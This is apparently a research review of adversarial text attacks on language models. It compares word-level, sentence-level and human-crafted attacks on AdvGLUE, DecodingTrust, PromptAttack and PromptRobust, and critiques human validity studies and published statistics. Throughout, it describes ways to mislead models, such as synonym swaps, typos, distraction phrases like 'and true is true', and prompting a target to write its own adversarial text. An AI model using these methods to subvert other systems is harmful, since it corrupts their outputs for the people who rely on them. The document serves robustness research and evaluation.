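Here $\bar{P}$ is the average share of annotator pairs who give an item the same label, and $\bar{P}_e$ is the share expected if annotators picked labels at random in the proportions found across the whole dataset. Five annotators form ten pairs. If they split four to one, six pairs agree, so $\bar{P} = 0.6$. With two equally common labels, $\bar{P}_e = 0.5$, so a dataset in which every item split four to one would have a kappa of 0.2. Kappa would be 1 if the annotators agreed unanimously on every item, and −0.2 if every item split three to two.

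| Task | Clean text | Adversarial, before curation | Adversarial, after curation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment | 0.74 | 0.26 | 0.52 |
| NLI, three labels (MNLI) | 0.62 | 0.33 | 0.67 |
| NLI, two labels (RTE) | 0.60 | 0.38 | 0.66 |
| Does the sentence contain the answer? | 0.68 | 0.11 | 0.44 |
| Duplicate questions | 0.69 | 0.30 | 0.51 |

Before curation, people often disagreed about what the adversarial text meant. They agreed more about TextBugger's text, with a kappa of 0.50 on sentiment, compared with 0.20 to 0.24 for the other word-level attacks. TextBugger's typos are easy to see but change the meaning comparatively little.

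The rise after curation is partly automatic, because Wang and colleagues had removed every item on which fewer than four of the five annotators agreed. The human accuracy of 85% to 92% that they report on the curated items is partly automatic too. They compared one annotator's answer with the majority's, and when at least four of five agree, a randomly chosen annotator has at least an 80% chance of matching the majority.

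### The items that skipped the check

The distraction and human-crafted items went through none of this. Wang and colleagues considered them valid by definition or because crowdworkers had already checked them, so they sampled about as many from each source as they had kept from each curated attack. The two groups total 1,760 items, or 35% of the test set.

Differences in how items were selected and checked affect any comparison of the families on AdvGLUE. Every word-level item and every rewrite had already misled three models, but the other items didn't have to. Their labels also depend on the original collections' checks, which were uneven. People had confirmed every ANLI item but only a sample of the StressTest number problems, and 9% of the labels in that sample didn't win a majority. If a similar share of the labels in AdvGLUE is doubtful, some apparent model errors on those items aren't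 errors.

The argument from definition is strongest for distractions, but a logical guarantee doesn't ensure that a reader can still follow the text.

### Do smaller changes keep the meaning?

While building RobTest, a toolkit for measuring robustness, Chen and colleagues first had people judge whether three popular kinds of attack were valid, with no special limit on the size of the changes. Only 25.5% of contextual replacements, 20.0% of synonym replacements and 31.5% of typo attacks were judged valid. One invalid example in the paper is a BERT-ATTACK change from "I love the way" to "I hate the way".

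Three annotators then judged 50 successful adversarial texts for each type of attack at each of five sizes. They saw the original text, its label and the changed text. They were to reject the changed text if it was hard to understand, if the label no longer held, or if the part of the text that determined the label had changed its meaning.

| Size of change | Typos | Synonyms | Contextual replacements | Syntax rewrites | Distractions |
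|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 96% | 44% | 46% | – | 98% |
| 0.1 | 94% | 32% | 44% | 28% | 94% |
| 0.3 | 26% | 20% | 32% | 6% | 94% |
| 0.5 | 6% | 14% | 20% | 2% | 82% |
| 0.8 | 2% | 14% | 6% | 0% | 64% |

In every column, validity falls as the change grows. The sizes aren't equivalent across types of change, because RobTest measures typos by the share of characters changed, replacements by the share of words changed, and sentence-level changes by one minus the cosine between the vectors of the original and changed sentences. For word replacements, a size of 0.1 means two changed words in a 20-word sentence, but it has no equally simple interpretation for a paraphrase.

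Even so, the kind of change matters more than its size. The smallest synonym swaps were valid less often than the largest distractions. Changing only the endings of words, such as "watch" to "watched", was at least 98% valid at every size. The two sentence-level methods are at opposite extremes of validity, so a single figure for that family is hard to interpret. Annotators rejected up to 36% of the distractions, which AdvGLUE exempts from checking.

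Chen and colleagues also found that the size of a change tracked the annotators' judgments more consistently than any of the usual automatic filters (grammar errors, sentence similarity and perplexity). Their RobTest scores therefore give more weight to a model's performance under small changes rather than trying to discard every invalid example.

### What 378 readers noticed

Dyrmishi and colleagues ran the largest reader study of word-level attacks, with 378 adults, 200 of them recruited through the crowdsourcing site Prolific. In the earlier attack papers they reviewed, most human evaluations had involved 20 people or fewer, and three papers had no human evaluation. They showed the participants over 3,000 short texts from film and business reviews. The adversarial texts came from nine attacks on DistilBERT, a smaller version of BERT.

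Each participant completed three tasks:

1. Read five adversarial and five unrelated original texts one at a time. For each, give the sentiment, judge the grammar and clarity, and decide whether a person wrote it or a computer altered it. If it seemed altered, mark the changed words.
2. Read four more adversarial texts, this time knowing how many words had changed, and mark that many.
3. Compare those four with their originals and judge whether the attack had added grammar errors or changed the meaning.

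In the table, "changed words found" comes from the second task and "added grammar errors" from the third.

| Text | Original label given | Judged computer-altered | Changed words found | Added grammar errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Originals | 88.8% | 21.4% | – | – |
| IGA | 87.5% | 59.1% | 57.8% | 47.0% |
| Kuleshov | 86.8% | 63.9% | 65.9% | 43.9% |
| TextFooler | 85.9% | 61.5% | 54.7% | 50.5% |
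| FGA | 84.2% | 46.5% | 46.3% | 34.5% |
| PWWS | 74.8% | 65.5% | 63.7% | 48.0% |
| BERT-ATTACK | 71.1% | 63.9% | 44.3% | 55.4% |
| SememePSO | 63.5% | 68.5% | 54.7% | 39.1% |
| BAE | 55.4% | 50.6% | 45.3% | 29.0% |
| CLARE | 55.4% | 55.9% | 39.4% | 16.4% |
| All nine attacks | 71.9% | 60.3% | 52.4% | 40.6% |

Participants gave the wrong label to 28% of the adversarial texts and 11% of the originals, so the attacks account for about 17 percentage points of the error rate. Their accuracy on four of the attacks was not significantly different from their accuracy on the originals, but on BAE and CLARE it was barely better than guessing between two labels.

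BAE and CLARE also raised less suspicion than most other attacks. Both take their replacements from a masked language model, which can suggest a word with the opposite meaning that still fits the sentence well. With the Kuleshov attack, by contrast, readers nearly always understood the sentiment but could often tell that something was wrong. An attack may score well on a naturalness test by producing a fluent sentence with a different meaning.

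TextFooler's high validity seems to conflict with the results of AdvGLUE, whose annotators rejected two thirds of the TextFooler examples they saw. But AdvGLUE required four matching votes out of five, covered harder tasks than sentiment classification, and showed annotators only examples that had misled three models.

When participants knew how many words had changed, they found 52% of them. Random marking would have found nearly a quarter, since that was the average share of words changed in these texts. In the first task, where participants didn't know the number, they found 45% of the changed words in texts they already suspected. Lack of clarity was a strong cue, as participants suspected 87% of the texts whose meaning they rated "not clear" and 26% of those they rated "very clear".

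The grammar results are harder to trust. Dyrmishi and colleagues report that participants saw errors in 38.9% of adversarial texts when they read them alone, and were more suspicious of texts without errors (73.0%) than of texts with them (44.6%). BERT-ATTACK had the fewest errors by this measure and CLARE the most, but the comparison with the originals gave the opposite result. Reported errors also became rarer as more words changed, though an automatic grammar checker found the opposite. These results would all make sense if "yes" meant that a text had no errors, and the printed question does ask whether the text respects grammar rules. The 40.6% in the table comes from a separate question about added errors, so it isn't affected.

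In the study by Dyrmishi and colleagues, readers judged that texts with a larger share of changed words kept less of their meaning, as in RobTest, and were more suspicious of them. The study found no relation between the share of changed words and validity, which seems to contradict RobTest. However, it tested validity by asking readers only for the sentiment, and a review can lose much of its content and still sound positive.

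These texts were more heavily altered than AdvGLUE's. Only about a fifth of the judgements in the first task were about texts with up to 15% of their words changed, and some texts had up to 40% changed. FGA and IGA change at most 20% of the words, which may have helped FGA get the lowest suspicion rate of the nine. All the texts were 50 words or shorter, and readers may be less likely to notice a few odd words in a long document.

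### Finding a change in a long document

Lin and colleagues tested whether 31 graduate students who knew machine learning could spot attacked text. In one task, the students saw an original scientific paper beside an attacked version and had to pick the attacked one. In another, they saw only an attacked paper, were told which method had altered it, and had to find the altered paragraph.

| Attack | Type of change | Picked the attacked paper | Could not tell | Found the paragraph |
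|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepWordBug | typos | 62% | 55% | 96% |
| PuncAttack | stray punctuation | 88% | 41% | 69% |
| TextFooler | synonyms | 63% | 45% | 26% |
| BERT-ATTACK | contextual replacements | 50% | 72% | 8% |
| StyleAdv | sentences in a biblical style | 73% | 24% | 21% |

Students who looked for typos nearly always found them, but they rarely found replaced words. StyleAdv, the only sentence-level attack, was fairly easy to recognise beside the original but hard to locate without it. This fits the idea that readers notice a paraphrase mainly by comparing it with the original, although biblical style is unusually conspicuous in a machine learning paper.

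The samples are small. The success rates must exclude students who couldn't tell, because 62% and 55% add up to more than 100%. All the published percentages fit 29 answers per attack. If that is the number, the 50% for BERT-ATTACK means four correct answers out of eight. The differences in the last column are large enough to take seriously, but those in the first are too small to support a ranking.

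### Rewrites by language models

No published reader study appears to compare all three families. Lin and colleagues left out human-crafted examples, Dyrmishi and colleagues tested only word-level attacks, and the comparison of crowdworkers with four programs covered only single-word replacements. Research on how people perceive adversarial text is still limited, according to *What the Eyes See, the LLMs Miss* (2026).

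Recent studies of paraphrases by language models report more favourable results than the word-level studies, but they used easier questions or few readers. Kaneko had three doctoral students rate 64 paraphrased abstracts from 0 to 2 for meaning and naturalness. The paraphrases optimised to raise review scores averaged 1.73 for meaning and 1.70 for naturalness, about the same as ordinary paraphrases (1.67 and 1.63), so the optimisation didn't visibly damage the text. Kaneko also tested PAIR, an attack that isn't required to preserve meaning. Its abstracts scored 1.47 for naturalness but only 0.57 for meaning, so a fluent abstract can describe different research.

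The optimised paraphrases didn't always keep the meaning either. If every imperfect rating was a 1, an average of 1.73 means that about a quarter of the ratings found some difference in meaning. A small change to an abstract may make it claim more than the paper supports, which would give a reviewer a legitimate reason to change the score. In the lie-detection experiment, Pfründer and colleagues also found that Llama's rewrites fit a summary of the original story as well as the original did, but a rewrite can change many details and still fit a summary.

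*Beyond Global Scalars* (2026) examines rewrites meant to evade detectors of machine-written text. Three annotators read 300 pairs and found at least 92% of the rewrites fluent and faithful to the topic. Their kappa was 0.71, which measures how much they agreed rather than how good the rewrites were. Staying on topic is also a weaker requirement than keeping the meaning, and "explicit relation discovery" would meet it.

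Larger studies usually have another language model judge the paraphrases. *SPARTA* (2025), which attacks models that outline objects in images from written instructions, tests such a judge against 310 hand-labelled pairs of original and adversarial instructions. The judge too often accepted pairs that weren't paraphrases, and most of its errors were among pairs it had given the top score of 5. Some of the rewrites, mostly from the PAIR attack, were more than twice as long as the original, and a few read like riddles.

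## Which family does most damage on the same test set?

AdvGLUE contains all three families, so they can be ranked with every model facing the same items. Two papers report results in enough detail to do this. The original AdvGLUE paper tested fine-tuned models, meaning models trained separately for each task, and human-crafted items did the most damage to nearly all of them. *DecodingTrust* later tested the March 2023 versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Sentence-level attacks did the most damage to GPT-4, while human-crafted items did no more damage than single-word changes. All these models are long out of date, so their scores don't show how a current model would do.

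### The fine-tuned models of 2021

The AdvGLUE paper reports accuracy in eleven categories: five kinds of word-level change, two kinds of sentence-level change (rewriting and distraction) and four human-crafted collections. The table below averages these categories by family, which the paper does not do, and gives each category equal weight. SMART, FreeLB and InfoBERT are training methods meant to make BERT or RoBERTa harder to mislead, and the other names are models of the same period.

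| Model | Word-level | Rewriting | Distraction | Sentence-level average | Human-crafted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 39.8% | 44.9% | 24.2% | 34.5% | 15.9% |
| BERT with SMART | 39.0% | 40.7% | 16.6% | 28.7% | 9.7% |
| ELECTRA | 46.0% | 43.5% | 33.3% | 38.4% | 34.5% |
| RoBERTa | 56.0% | 50.5% | 41.9% | 46.2% | 29.5% |
| RoBERTa with InfoBERT | 55.4% | 44.6% | 31.5% | 38.0% | 33.7% |
| RoBERTa with FreeLB | 52.3% | 50.8% | 37.7% | 44.2% | 46.1% |
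| RoBERTa with SMART | 62.0% | 55.3% | 40.1% | 47.7% | 28.7% |
| T5 | 62.2% | 50.5% | 42.2% | 46.4% | 40.5% |
| ALBERT | 67.5% | 63.8% | 49.1% | 56.5% | 39.0% |
| DeBERTa | 67.2% | 57.4% | 47.2% | 52.3% | 43.6% |

Nine of the ten models did best on word-level items, worse on sentence-level items and worst on human-crafted ones. Only FreeLB broke this order, by just two points. Every family pushed scores far below those on the ordinary GLUE tasks, where DeBERTa averaged 92.7% and BERT 85.8%.

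Part of the gap comes from the mix of tasks. NLI with three possible answers makes up half of the human-crafted average but a fifth of the word-level average. Random guessing would therefore score about 42% on the human-crafted categories and 47% on the word-level ones. That difference accounts for only about 5 of the 24 points between DeBERTa's two scores.

Distraction lowered accuracy more than rewriting did in all ten models, by 8 to 24 points. A fixed phrase such as "and true is true" did more harm than the best rewrites found by search, even though only the rewrites had to mislead other models to enter the test set.

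Without distraction, the sentence-level family would do about as much damage as the word-level one. BERT, with or without SMART, scored higher on sentence-level rewrites than on word-level items. Distraction would be the most damaging family for ELECTRA, InfoBERT and FreeLB if it were counted separately.

### Four collections with little in common

The human-crafted average combines four very different sets of results:

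| Collection | Items | BERT | T5 | FreeLB | DeBERTa | Average of all ten models |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CheckList templates | 303 | 16.3% | 69.0% | 66.9% | 45.1% | 39.5% |
| StressTest numbers | 194 | 23.2% | 23.2% | 23.7% | 52.1% | 30.6% |
| ANLI | 193 | 13.5% | 17.1% | 29.0% | 22.8% | 19.3% |
| AdvSQuAD | 57 | 10.5% | 52.6% | 64.9% | 54.4% | 39.1% |

T5 scored 69.0% on the "human-crafted" CheckList items, its highest score in any of the eleven categories. FreeLB's two best categories were also human-crafted. On StressTest, though, both models did about as badly as BERT.

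No model reached 30% on ANLI, which contains only items that had already misled BERT or RoBERTa, while guessing would give about 33%. Without ANLI, human-crafted items would no longer be the most damaging family for T5 or InfoBERT, and DeBERTa's gap between sentence-level and human-crafted items would shrink from 9 points to 2. The 2021 ranking therefore depends a good deal on ANLI, although BERT, RoBERTa and ALBERT would still show a clear gap without it.

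The correct response to all 57 AdvSQuAD items is "no", meaning that the sentence doesn't contain the answer to the question. A program that always replied "no" would score 100%, and one that took shared words as a sign of an answer would score close to zero. The ten models got between 1 and 37 items right. Those scores partly reflect each model's tendency to answer "yes", which has little to do with who wrote the sentences.

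The word-level categories were much closer together. Averaged over the ten models, accuracy ranged from 51.7% on the combined attack, CompAttack, to 58.0% on BERT-ATTACK's contextual replacements. Wang and colleagues name typos and SememePSO's replacements as the most effective, but by this average the combined attack did more damage than either. Accuracy varied most between models on typos, where BERT scored 32.0%, its lowest in any word-level category, and DeBERTa scored 74.9%, its highest in any category.

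The training methods also helped against different families. FreeLB, which trains a model to withstand small shifts in its word vectors, raised RoBERTa's human-crafted average by 17 points but lowered its word-level average by 4. SMART, which has a similar aim, raised the word-level average by 6 points and left the human-crafted average almost unchanged. These differences would not show in a single AdvGLUE score, which combines all the families.

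### GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 in 2023

For *DecodingTrust*, Wang and colleagues gave the GPT models the same test items, with a short description of each task and no worked examples. The paper's attack success rates include every wrong answer, so subtracting the 2021 accuracies from 100 gives the same measure.

| Model | Word-level | Sentence-level | Human-crafted |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 60.2% | 65.5% | 84.1% |
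| DeBERTa | 32.8% | 47.7% | 56.4% |
| GPT-3.5, as printed | 27.5% | 42.3% | 40.8% |
| GPT-4 | 19.8% | 31.6% | 19.6% |

For GPT-4, the human-crafted family fell from first place to a tie for last. The family's rate was less than half its rate for GPT-3.5, while the rates for the other two families fell by roughly 8 and 11 points. Wang and colleagues conclude that sentence-level attacks were the most effective against both GPT models. They rank human-crafted items second for GPT-3.5 and level with word-level attacks for GPT-4.

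The conclusion about GPT-3.5 has a problem. Its printed sentence-level average doesn't match the five rates it is supposed to summarise:

$$\frac{31.92 + 37.50 + 39.05 + 50.13 + 42.44}{5} = 40.21$$

The printed family average is 42.27%. If it were 40.21%, human-crafted items (40.76%) would narrowly rank first. The other five family averages for the two GPT models are correct.

The average may also be right and one of the five rates wrong. The most likely error is GPT-3.5's 37.50% for SCPN. It looks like a copying error because GPT-4's rate for SCPN is also 37.50%, and the two models' rates match on none of the other thirteen attacks. If GPT-3.5's real rate was 47.8%, the printed average would be correct and sentence-level attacks would stay ahead.

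Later versions don't settle the matter, because Wang and colleagues' 2023 NeurIPS paper still describes sentence-level changes as the most transferable, and a February 2024 copy of the full report still gives 42.27%.

### What the GPT averages hide

The individual rates vary far more than the family averages:

| Attack or collection | Family | Items | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TextBugger | word | 933 | 19.5% | 9.4% |
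| TextFooler | word | 431 | 30.3% | 24.9% |
| BERT-ATTACK | word | 324 | 31.0% | 23.7% |
| SememePSO | word | 496 | 31.7% | 20.9% |
| SemAttack | word | 362 | 24.8% | 20.2% |
| T3 | sentence | 672 with SCPN and AdvFever | 31.9% | 22.6% |
| SCPN | sentence | see T3 | 37.5% | 37.5% |
| AdvFever | sentence | see T3 | 39.1% | 27.5% |
| StressTest distractions | sentence | 1,013 with CheckList | 50.1% | 37.2% |
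| CheckList distractions | sentence | see StressTest | 42.4% | 33.3% |
| ANLI | human | 193 | 61.1% | 36.8% |
| StressTest numbers | human | 194 | 49.0% | 29.4% |
| CheckList templates | human | 303 | 42.5% | 12.3% |
| AdvSQuAD | human | 57 | 10.5% | 0.0% |

GPT-4's average error rate of 19.6% on human-crafted text includes 71 errors on 193 ANLI items and none on AdvSQuAD. Its ANLI error rate is nearly as high as its worst sentence-level rates, so human-written text still misleads it. GPT-4 improved most over GPT-3.5 on the CheckList templates, where it failed less than a third as often.

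Distraction again misled the models more often than rewriting on average, at 46% against 36% for GPT-3.5 and 35% against 29% for GPT-4. The exception is SCPN, a rewriting attack that misled GPT-4 slightly more often than either distraction attack. The word-level typos that had misled BERT on two items out of three misled GPT-4 on fewer than one in ten. Typos make up more than a third of the word-level items, so the word-level family looks weaker when they are given more weight.

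A plain average of attacks gives AdvSQuAD's 57 items as much influence as CheckList's 303. Other ways of averaging are just as defensible, and they change the order for GPT-3.5:

| How the rates are averaged | GPT-3.5: word / sentence / human | GPT-4: word / sentence / human |
|---|---|---|
| Every attack equal | 27% / 40% / 41% | 20% / 32% / 20% |
| Rewriting and distraction equal, as in the 2021 averages | 27% / 41% / 41% | 20% / 32% / 20% |
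| Every item equal (approximate) | 26% / 42% / 47% | 18% / 33% / 22% |
| Every attack equal, without AdvSQuAD | 27% / 40% / 51% | 20% / 32% / 26% |

In the second row, GPT-3.5's sentence-level average is 41.2%, just ahead of the human-crafted 40.8%. In the last two rows, human-crafted items lead by 5 to 11 points, and they would still lead in both with a corrected SCPN rate of 47.8%. The third row is approximate because most of the published rates are averages over tasks and the numbers of items for some attacks are not known. GPT-4's order varies less. Sentence-level attacks come first in every row, and human-crafted items either come second or tie with word-level attacks, depending on the weighting.

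### Which differences are large enough?

Chance alone could easily produce some of these differences. GPT-3.5's 10.5% error rate on AdvSQuAD is 6 errors in only 57 items, so its underlying rate could be anywhere from about 5% to 21%. GPT-4 made no errors there, but its underlying rate could still be up to 6%. The margin of error for the ANLI and StressTest numbers is about 7 points either way.

AdvFever is the least reliable part of the sentence-level average. It makes up a fifth of that average but supplied only about 16 of the 672 rewrites, an estimate based on how many of each program's examples survived AdvGLUE's filtering. A single answer therefore changes AdvFever's rate by about 6 points and the family average by more than 1.

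Allowing for this, the sentence-level averages have a margin of error of about 5 points, the human-crafted averages 3 or 4, and the word-level averages about 2. These margins are probably too small, because AdvGLUE often contains several altered versions of the same sentence, and a model that fails on one may well fail on the others.

Three results are still comfortably outside the margins:

- GPT-4 failed more often on sentence-level attacks than on either of the other families.
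- GPT-3.5 failed more often on sentence-level and human-crafted items than on word-level ones.
- DeBERTa's scores on the three families really did differ, in the order word-level, sentence-level, human-crafted.

For GPT-3.5, the gap between sentence-level and human-crafted items is too small to support a ranking, whether it is 0.6 points in one direction or 1.5 in the other. The same is true of the gap between word-level and human-crafted items for GPT-4, and between sentence-level and human-crafted items for three of the older models, ELECTRA, InfoBERT and FreeLB.

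### How much of this did the attacks cause?

These success rates include errors that the models would have made on clean text, and *DecodingTrust* gives the figures needed to estimate how many. On clean versions of the tasks, GPT-4 was wrong 12.4% of the time and GPT-3.5 20.9%. Subtracting these from the family rates leaves the errors that the attacks added:

| Model | Errors on clean text | Added by word-level attacks | Added by sentence-level attacks |
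|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 20.9% | 7 points | 19 points (21 with the printed average) |
| GPT-4 | 12.4% | 7 points | 19 points |

By this estimate, the two automated families did about the same damage to both models. Attacks succeeded less often against GPT-4 almost entirely because it was better at the tasks. The same subtraction can't be done for the human-crafted items because they have no clean originals.

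The estimate is rough, because the clean figure averages over all the tasks while each attack covers its own mix of them. GPT-4's accuracy on film reviews fell from 87.4% to 69.9% under attack, but on duplicate questions it rose slightly, from 91.9% to 92.2%. The word-level attacks include duplicate questions and the distractions don't, which makes the word-level attacks look less damaging on average. Some of the 12-point difference between the two families may therefore come from the tasks.

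(The overall drop needs a small correction too. The paper gives GPT-4's loss as 8.97 points, but a fall from 87.61% to 78.18% is 9.43. The printed number matches the result for a different prompt in the same table.)

Warning the models didn't help much. In one version of the prompt, Wang and colleagues told them that an adversary might have added typos, grammatical errors or synonyms, and asked them to ignore such changes. GPT-4's accuracy rose only from 78.2% to 78.4%, while GPT-3.5's fell from 67.4% to 64.1%. GPT-3.5 gave an answer outside the permitted choices on almost 10% of items with the warning, compared with about 2% without it.

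### Other early tests of ChatGPT

Most other early studies report AdvGLUE results by task, so their results can't be used to rank the families. Wang, Hu and colleagues (2023) provide one useful figure in *On the Robustness of ChatGPT*, because they also tested ChatGPT separately on ANLI. It answered 55.3% of all 1,200 test items from ANLI's third round wrongly, compared with 66.7% for random guessing.

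On AdvGLUE's small public set of 121 MNLI items, which has the same three possible answers as ANLI but mixes all the families, ChatGPT was wrong only 32.2% of the time. Its error rate on those items was 26 points lower than that of BART, a much smaller model trained on NLI. On ANLI it was only 2 points lower, a difference that could be chance. ChatGPT's general improvement evidently did little to address what makes ANLI hard, which agrees with the 61.1% error rate for GPT-3.5 in *DecodingTrust*.

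*Robustness Over Time* (Liu, Cong and colleagues, 2023) tested successive versions of GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4o on AdvGLUE and found no steady improvement. It reports results by task and by the part of the prompt attacked, so they don't help rank the three families.

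## What happens when the attack is made for the model, or aimed at its instructions?

The searches behind AdvGLUE ran on BERT and RoBERTa, so a chat model might withstand the resulting text simply because it works differently. Three studies from 2023 tried other methods. For *DecodingTrust*, Wang and colleagues ran the word-level searches on newer surrogate models. Xu and colleagues had the target model write the adversarial text itself, and Zhu and colleagues changed only the instruction that precedes the test items. The models they tested, including GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 2, are long out of date, but attacks from 2025 and 2026 apply similar ideas to later models.

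### Old searches on new surrogates

To make AdvGLUE++, Wang and colleagues ran five word-level searches on three open chat models, Alpaca, Vicuna and StableVicuna. They started from the development sets of the GLUE tasks, sampling 1,000 items from each of the larger sets, and gave the altered texts to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. This is still a transferred attack on the GPT models, but the surrogates resemble them more closely than BERT does. Alpaca, for example, was trained on data that GPT-3.5 produced.

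The table gives success rates averaged over the tasks, counting every wrong answer.

| Attack | Alpaca text: GPT-3.5 / GPT-4 | Vicuna text: GPT-3.5 / GPT-4 | StableVicuna text: GPT-3.5 / GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| TextBugger | 32.6% / 28.1% | 45.7% / 34.1% | 40.3% / 35.5% |
| TextFooler | 44.0% / 40.9% | 64.6% / 57.2% | 37.1% / 28.9% |
| BERT-ATTACK | 52.6% / 52.3% | 62.7% / 50.8% | 42.2% / 38.8% |
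| SememePSO | 46.1% / 42.6% | 58.6% / 56.7% | 33.8% / 31.2% |
| SemAttack | 61.3% / 50.9% | 46.1% / 35.1% | 45.6% / 43.0% |
| Average | 47.8% / 40.5% | 55.6% / 46.8% | 39.8% / 35.5% |

Adversarial text built on Alpaca misled GPT-4 in 40.5% of cases on average, about twice the rate of the word-level items in AdvGLUE. GPT-4's rates are lower than GPT-3.5's mainly because GPT-4 made fewer mistakes to begin with. The Alpaca text lowered GPT-4's accuracy by 32 points and GPT-3.5's by 30.

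Wang and colleagues conclude that Alpaca's text transfers best, although the averages for Vicuna's text are higher. They base this on accuracy per task, which seems to give more weight to attacks that produced more texts. GPT-4 was wrong on 44% of the Alpaca text and 41% of the Vicuna text by that measure. Some of the Vicuna rates are also based on very few texts. They highlight a 100% success rate for BERT-ATTACK against GPT-3.5 on one version of the MNLI task, but the rates for three other attacks on that task are consistent with samples of only 11 to 17 texts.

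The results for duplicate questions are hard to believe. Text made to attack Alpaca misled GPT-4 in 72.6% of cases and GPT-3.5 in 71.2%, though guessing would be wrong only about half the time. GPT-4 had answered 92% of AdvGLUE's duplicate-question items correctly. Since two models of different ability both did worse than chance, and about equally badly, the most likely explanation is that many of the official answers are wrong. Replacing one word in a question can easily turn it into a different question. AdvGLUE's annotators rejected items like that, but AdvGLUE++ had no such filter.

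### How 40.5% became 6.6%

Xu and colleagues also tested GPT-3.5 on AdvGLUE++ and reported a success rate of 6.6%. This figure isn't directly comparable with the 40.5% for GPT-4, the stronger model, because they used a different formula and discarded most of the altered text.

They count only the items that the model first answered correctly. *DecodingTrust* has enough detail to estimate what this does to its own figures. GPT-3.5 was right on 79.1% of the clean items and 49.2% of the Alpaca text. If no wrong answer became right, its success rate by the narrower count is

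$$1 - \frac{49.2}{79.1} = 37.8\%$$

The same estimate gives 36% for Vicuna's text and 25% for StableVicuna's.

| Text and count | Success against GPT-3.5 |
|---|---|
| Alpaca text, all errors | 50.8% |
| Alpaca text, items first answered correctly (estimate) | 37.8% |
| AdvGLUE++, items first answered correctly | 39.2% |
| AdvGLUE++, same count, at most 15% of words changed | 6.6% |

The last two figures come from Xu and colleagues, who averaged over several versions of the task instruction. Their unfiltered 39.2% is close to the estimate for Alpaca, so the formula accounts for roughly 13 points of the gap. Another 33 points come from the limit on changed words, because about five in six of the texts that fooled GPT-3.5 had more than 15% of their words changed.

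The 6.6% success rate against GPT-3.5 understates how often lightly changed text misleads the model, because texts that break the limit are counted as failed attacks. If only a fifth of the texts stayed within the limit, for example, an overall rate of 6.6% would mean that a third of those texts succeeded.

Xu and colleagues call success rates without a filter meaningless, because the attack may have changed the text's meaning. That is a fair objection to the 39.2%, especially given the duplicate questions. But the limit is a crude substitute for human readers, since it rejects a single harmless synonym in a six-word sentence and accepts "love" changed to "hate" in a long one. The success rate for valid text could be well above 6.6%.

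### Asking the target to fool itself

PromptAttack gives the target model a clean text, its correct label and one of nine kinds of change to make. Some versions also include five examples of that change. Xu and colleagues tested it on GPT-3.5 and two sizes of Llama 2. The table shows how often attacks on GPT-3.5 succeeded, counting only items the model first answered correctly and averaging over six test sets.

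| Level | Change | Without examples | With examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Character | misspell up to two words | 10.1% | 10.0% |
| Character | change up to two letters | 14.6% | 16.6% |
| Character | add up to two stray characters at the end | 8.9% | 10.4% |
| Word | replace up to two words with synonyms | 3.2% | 6.8% |
| Word | delete up to two unimportant words | 5.3% | 8.4% |
| Word | add up to two neutral words | 9.7% | 13.4% |
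| Sentence | add a random username | 13.7% | 15.2% |
| Sentence | paraphrase | 9.6% | 15.0% |
| Sentence | change the syntax | 11.8% | 17.0% |

The averages are about 11% for character-level changes, 6% for word-level and 12% for sentence-level. With examples, they rise to 12%, 10% and 16%. Xu and colleagues conclude that sentence-level changes are the strongest, which agrees with *DecodingTrust*.

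However, the filter limited character-level and word-level text to changing at most 15% of the words, and exempted sentence-level text from this limit. The instructions allowed two changed words, but two changes fit within 15% only if the sentence has at least 14 words. Changing two words in a shorter sentence would therefore fail the filter. Text at all three levels also had to reach a minimum BERTScore, which was AdvGLUE's average for the task. That is demanding, since many of AdvGLUE's own items must fall below it.

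Most of the sentence-level attacks' lead also comes from film reviews. With examples, changing the syntax succeeded on 48.9% of the reviews but on at most 12.7% of the items in any other set.

| Items averaged | Character | Word | Sentence |
|---|---|---|---|
| All six sets, without examples | 11.2% | 6.1% | 11.7% |
| All six sets, with examples | 12.3% | 9.5% | 15.7% |
| Without film reviews, without examples | 11.7% | 5.4% | 10.7% |
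| Without film reviews, with examples | 13.0% | 8.3% | 11.3% |

Without the film reviews, character-level changes rank first. Word-level changes rank last in every row, so that part of the ranking is more secure. But their last place applies only to what a model writes when asked for a synonym. TextFooler tests dozens of replacements and keeps the ones that work, while PromptAttack makes one request and takes the result.

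PromptAttack's main figures count a success if any of the nine changes to a text works. By this measure, it misled GPT-3.5 on 42.5% of items, or 48.3% with examples. AdvGLUE misled it on 25.5%, but with only one altered text per item. If PromptAttack's nine changes worked independently, at least one would succeed on about 60% of items. The actual rate is lower, presumably because several changes tend to work on the same vulnerable texts.

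The results for Llama 2 are less stable. Trying all nine changes misled the smaller model on 51% of items and the larger one on 63%. When the smaller model was given examples of each change, the attack's success rate fell to 40%, partly because the model copied the arrows in those examples into its own sentences, which then failed the filter. Including worked examples in the task instruction also made a big difference. On one version of MNLI, PromptAttack misled the smaller model on 51% to 55% of items without them and 84% to 94% with them.

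Cleaning up the text first can prevent much of the damage. In *Large Language Model Sentinel*, Lin, Tanaka and Zhao (2024) used a second language model to correct spelling, remove stray symbols and improve the structure before the text reached the target model. PromptAttack's success rate on GPT-3.5 then fell from 42.5% to 14.0%, or from 48.3% to 19.4% with examples. These averages may slightly overstate the defence's effect, because the undefended rates are identical to those that Xu and colleagues published for the March 2023 version of GPT-3.5, while the defence ran on the June version.

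The clean-up worked least well on sentence-level text. On film reviews that PromptAttack had altered using examples, Llama 2's accuracy after the clean-up was 85% for character-level changes, 79% for word-level and 69% for sentence-level. A fluent paraphrase, unlike a typo, may contain nothing that a corrector can recognise as an error.

### Changing the instruction

A chat model usually gets an instruction, such as "decide whether this review is positive or negative", and then the review. The same instruction can precede thousands of reviews, so one badly worded version can lower the score on all of them. *PromptRobust* measures this effect. Zhu and colleagues applied seven attacks to instructions for 13 datasets, ranging from sentiment analysis to translation and mathematics, and tested six models. They chose instructions that worked well before the attack and reported the proportional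 loss in performance, called the performance drop rate.

| Change to the instruction | Method | Average drop |
|---|---|---|
| Contextual replacements | BERT-ATTACK | 33% |
| Synonyms | TextFooler | 31% |
| Wording modelled on speakers of other languages | translation into English | 22% |
| Typos and some synonyms | TextBugger | 21% |
| Typos | DeepWordBug | 17% |
| Random string added at the end | CheckList | 12% |
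| "And true is true" or a similar phrase added | StressTest | 11% |

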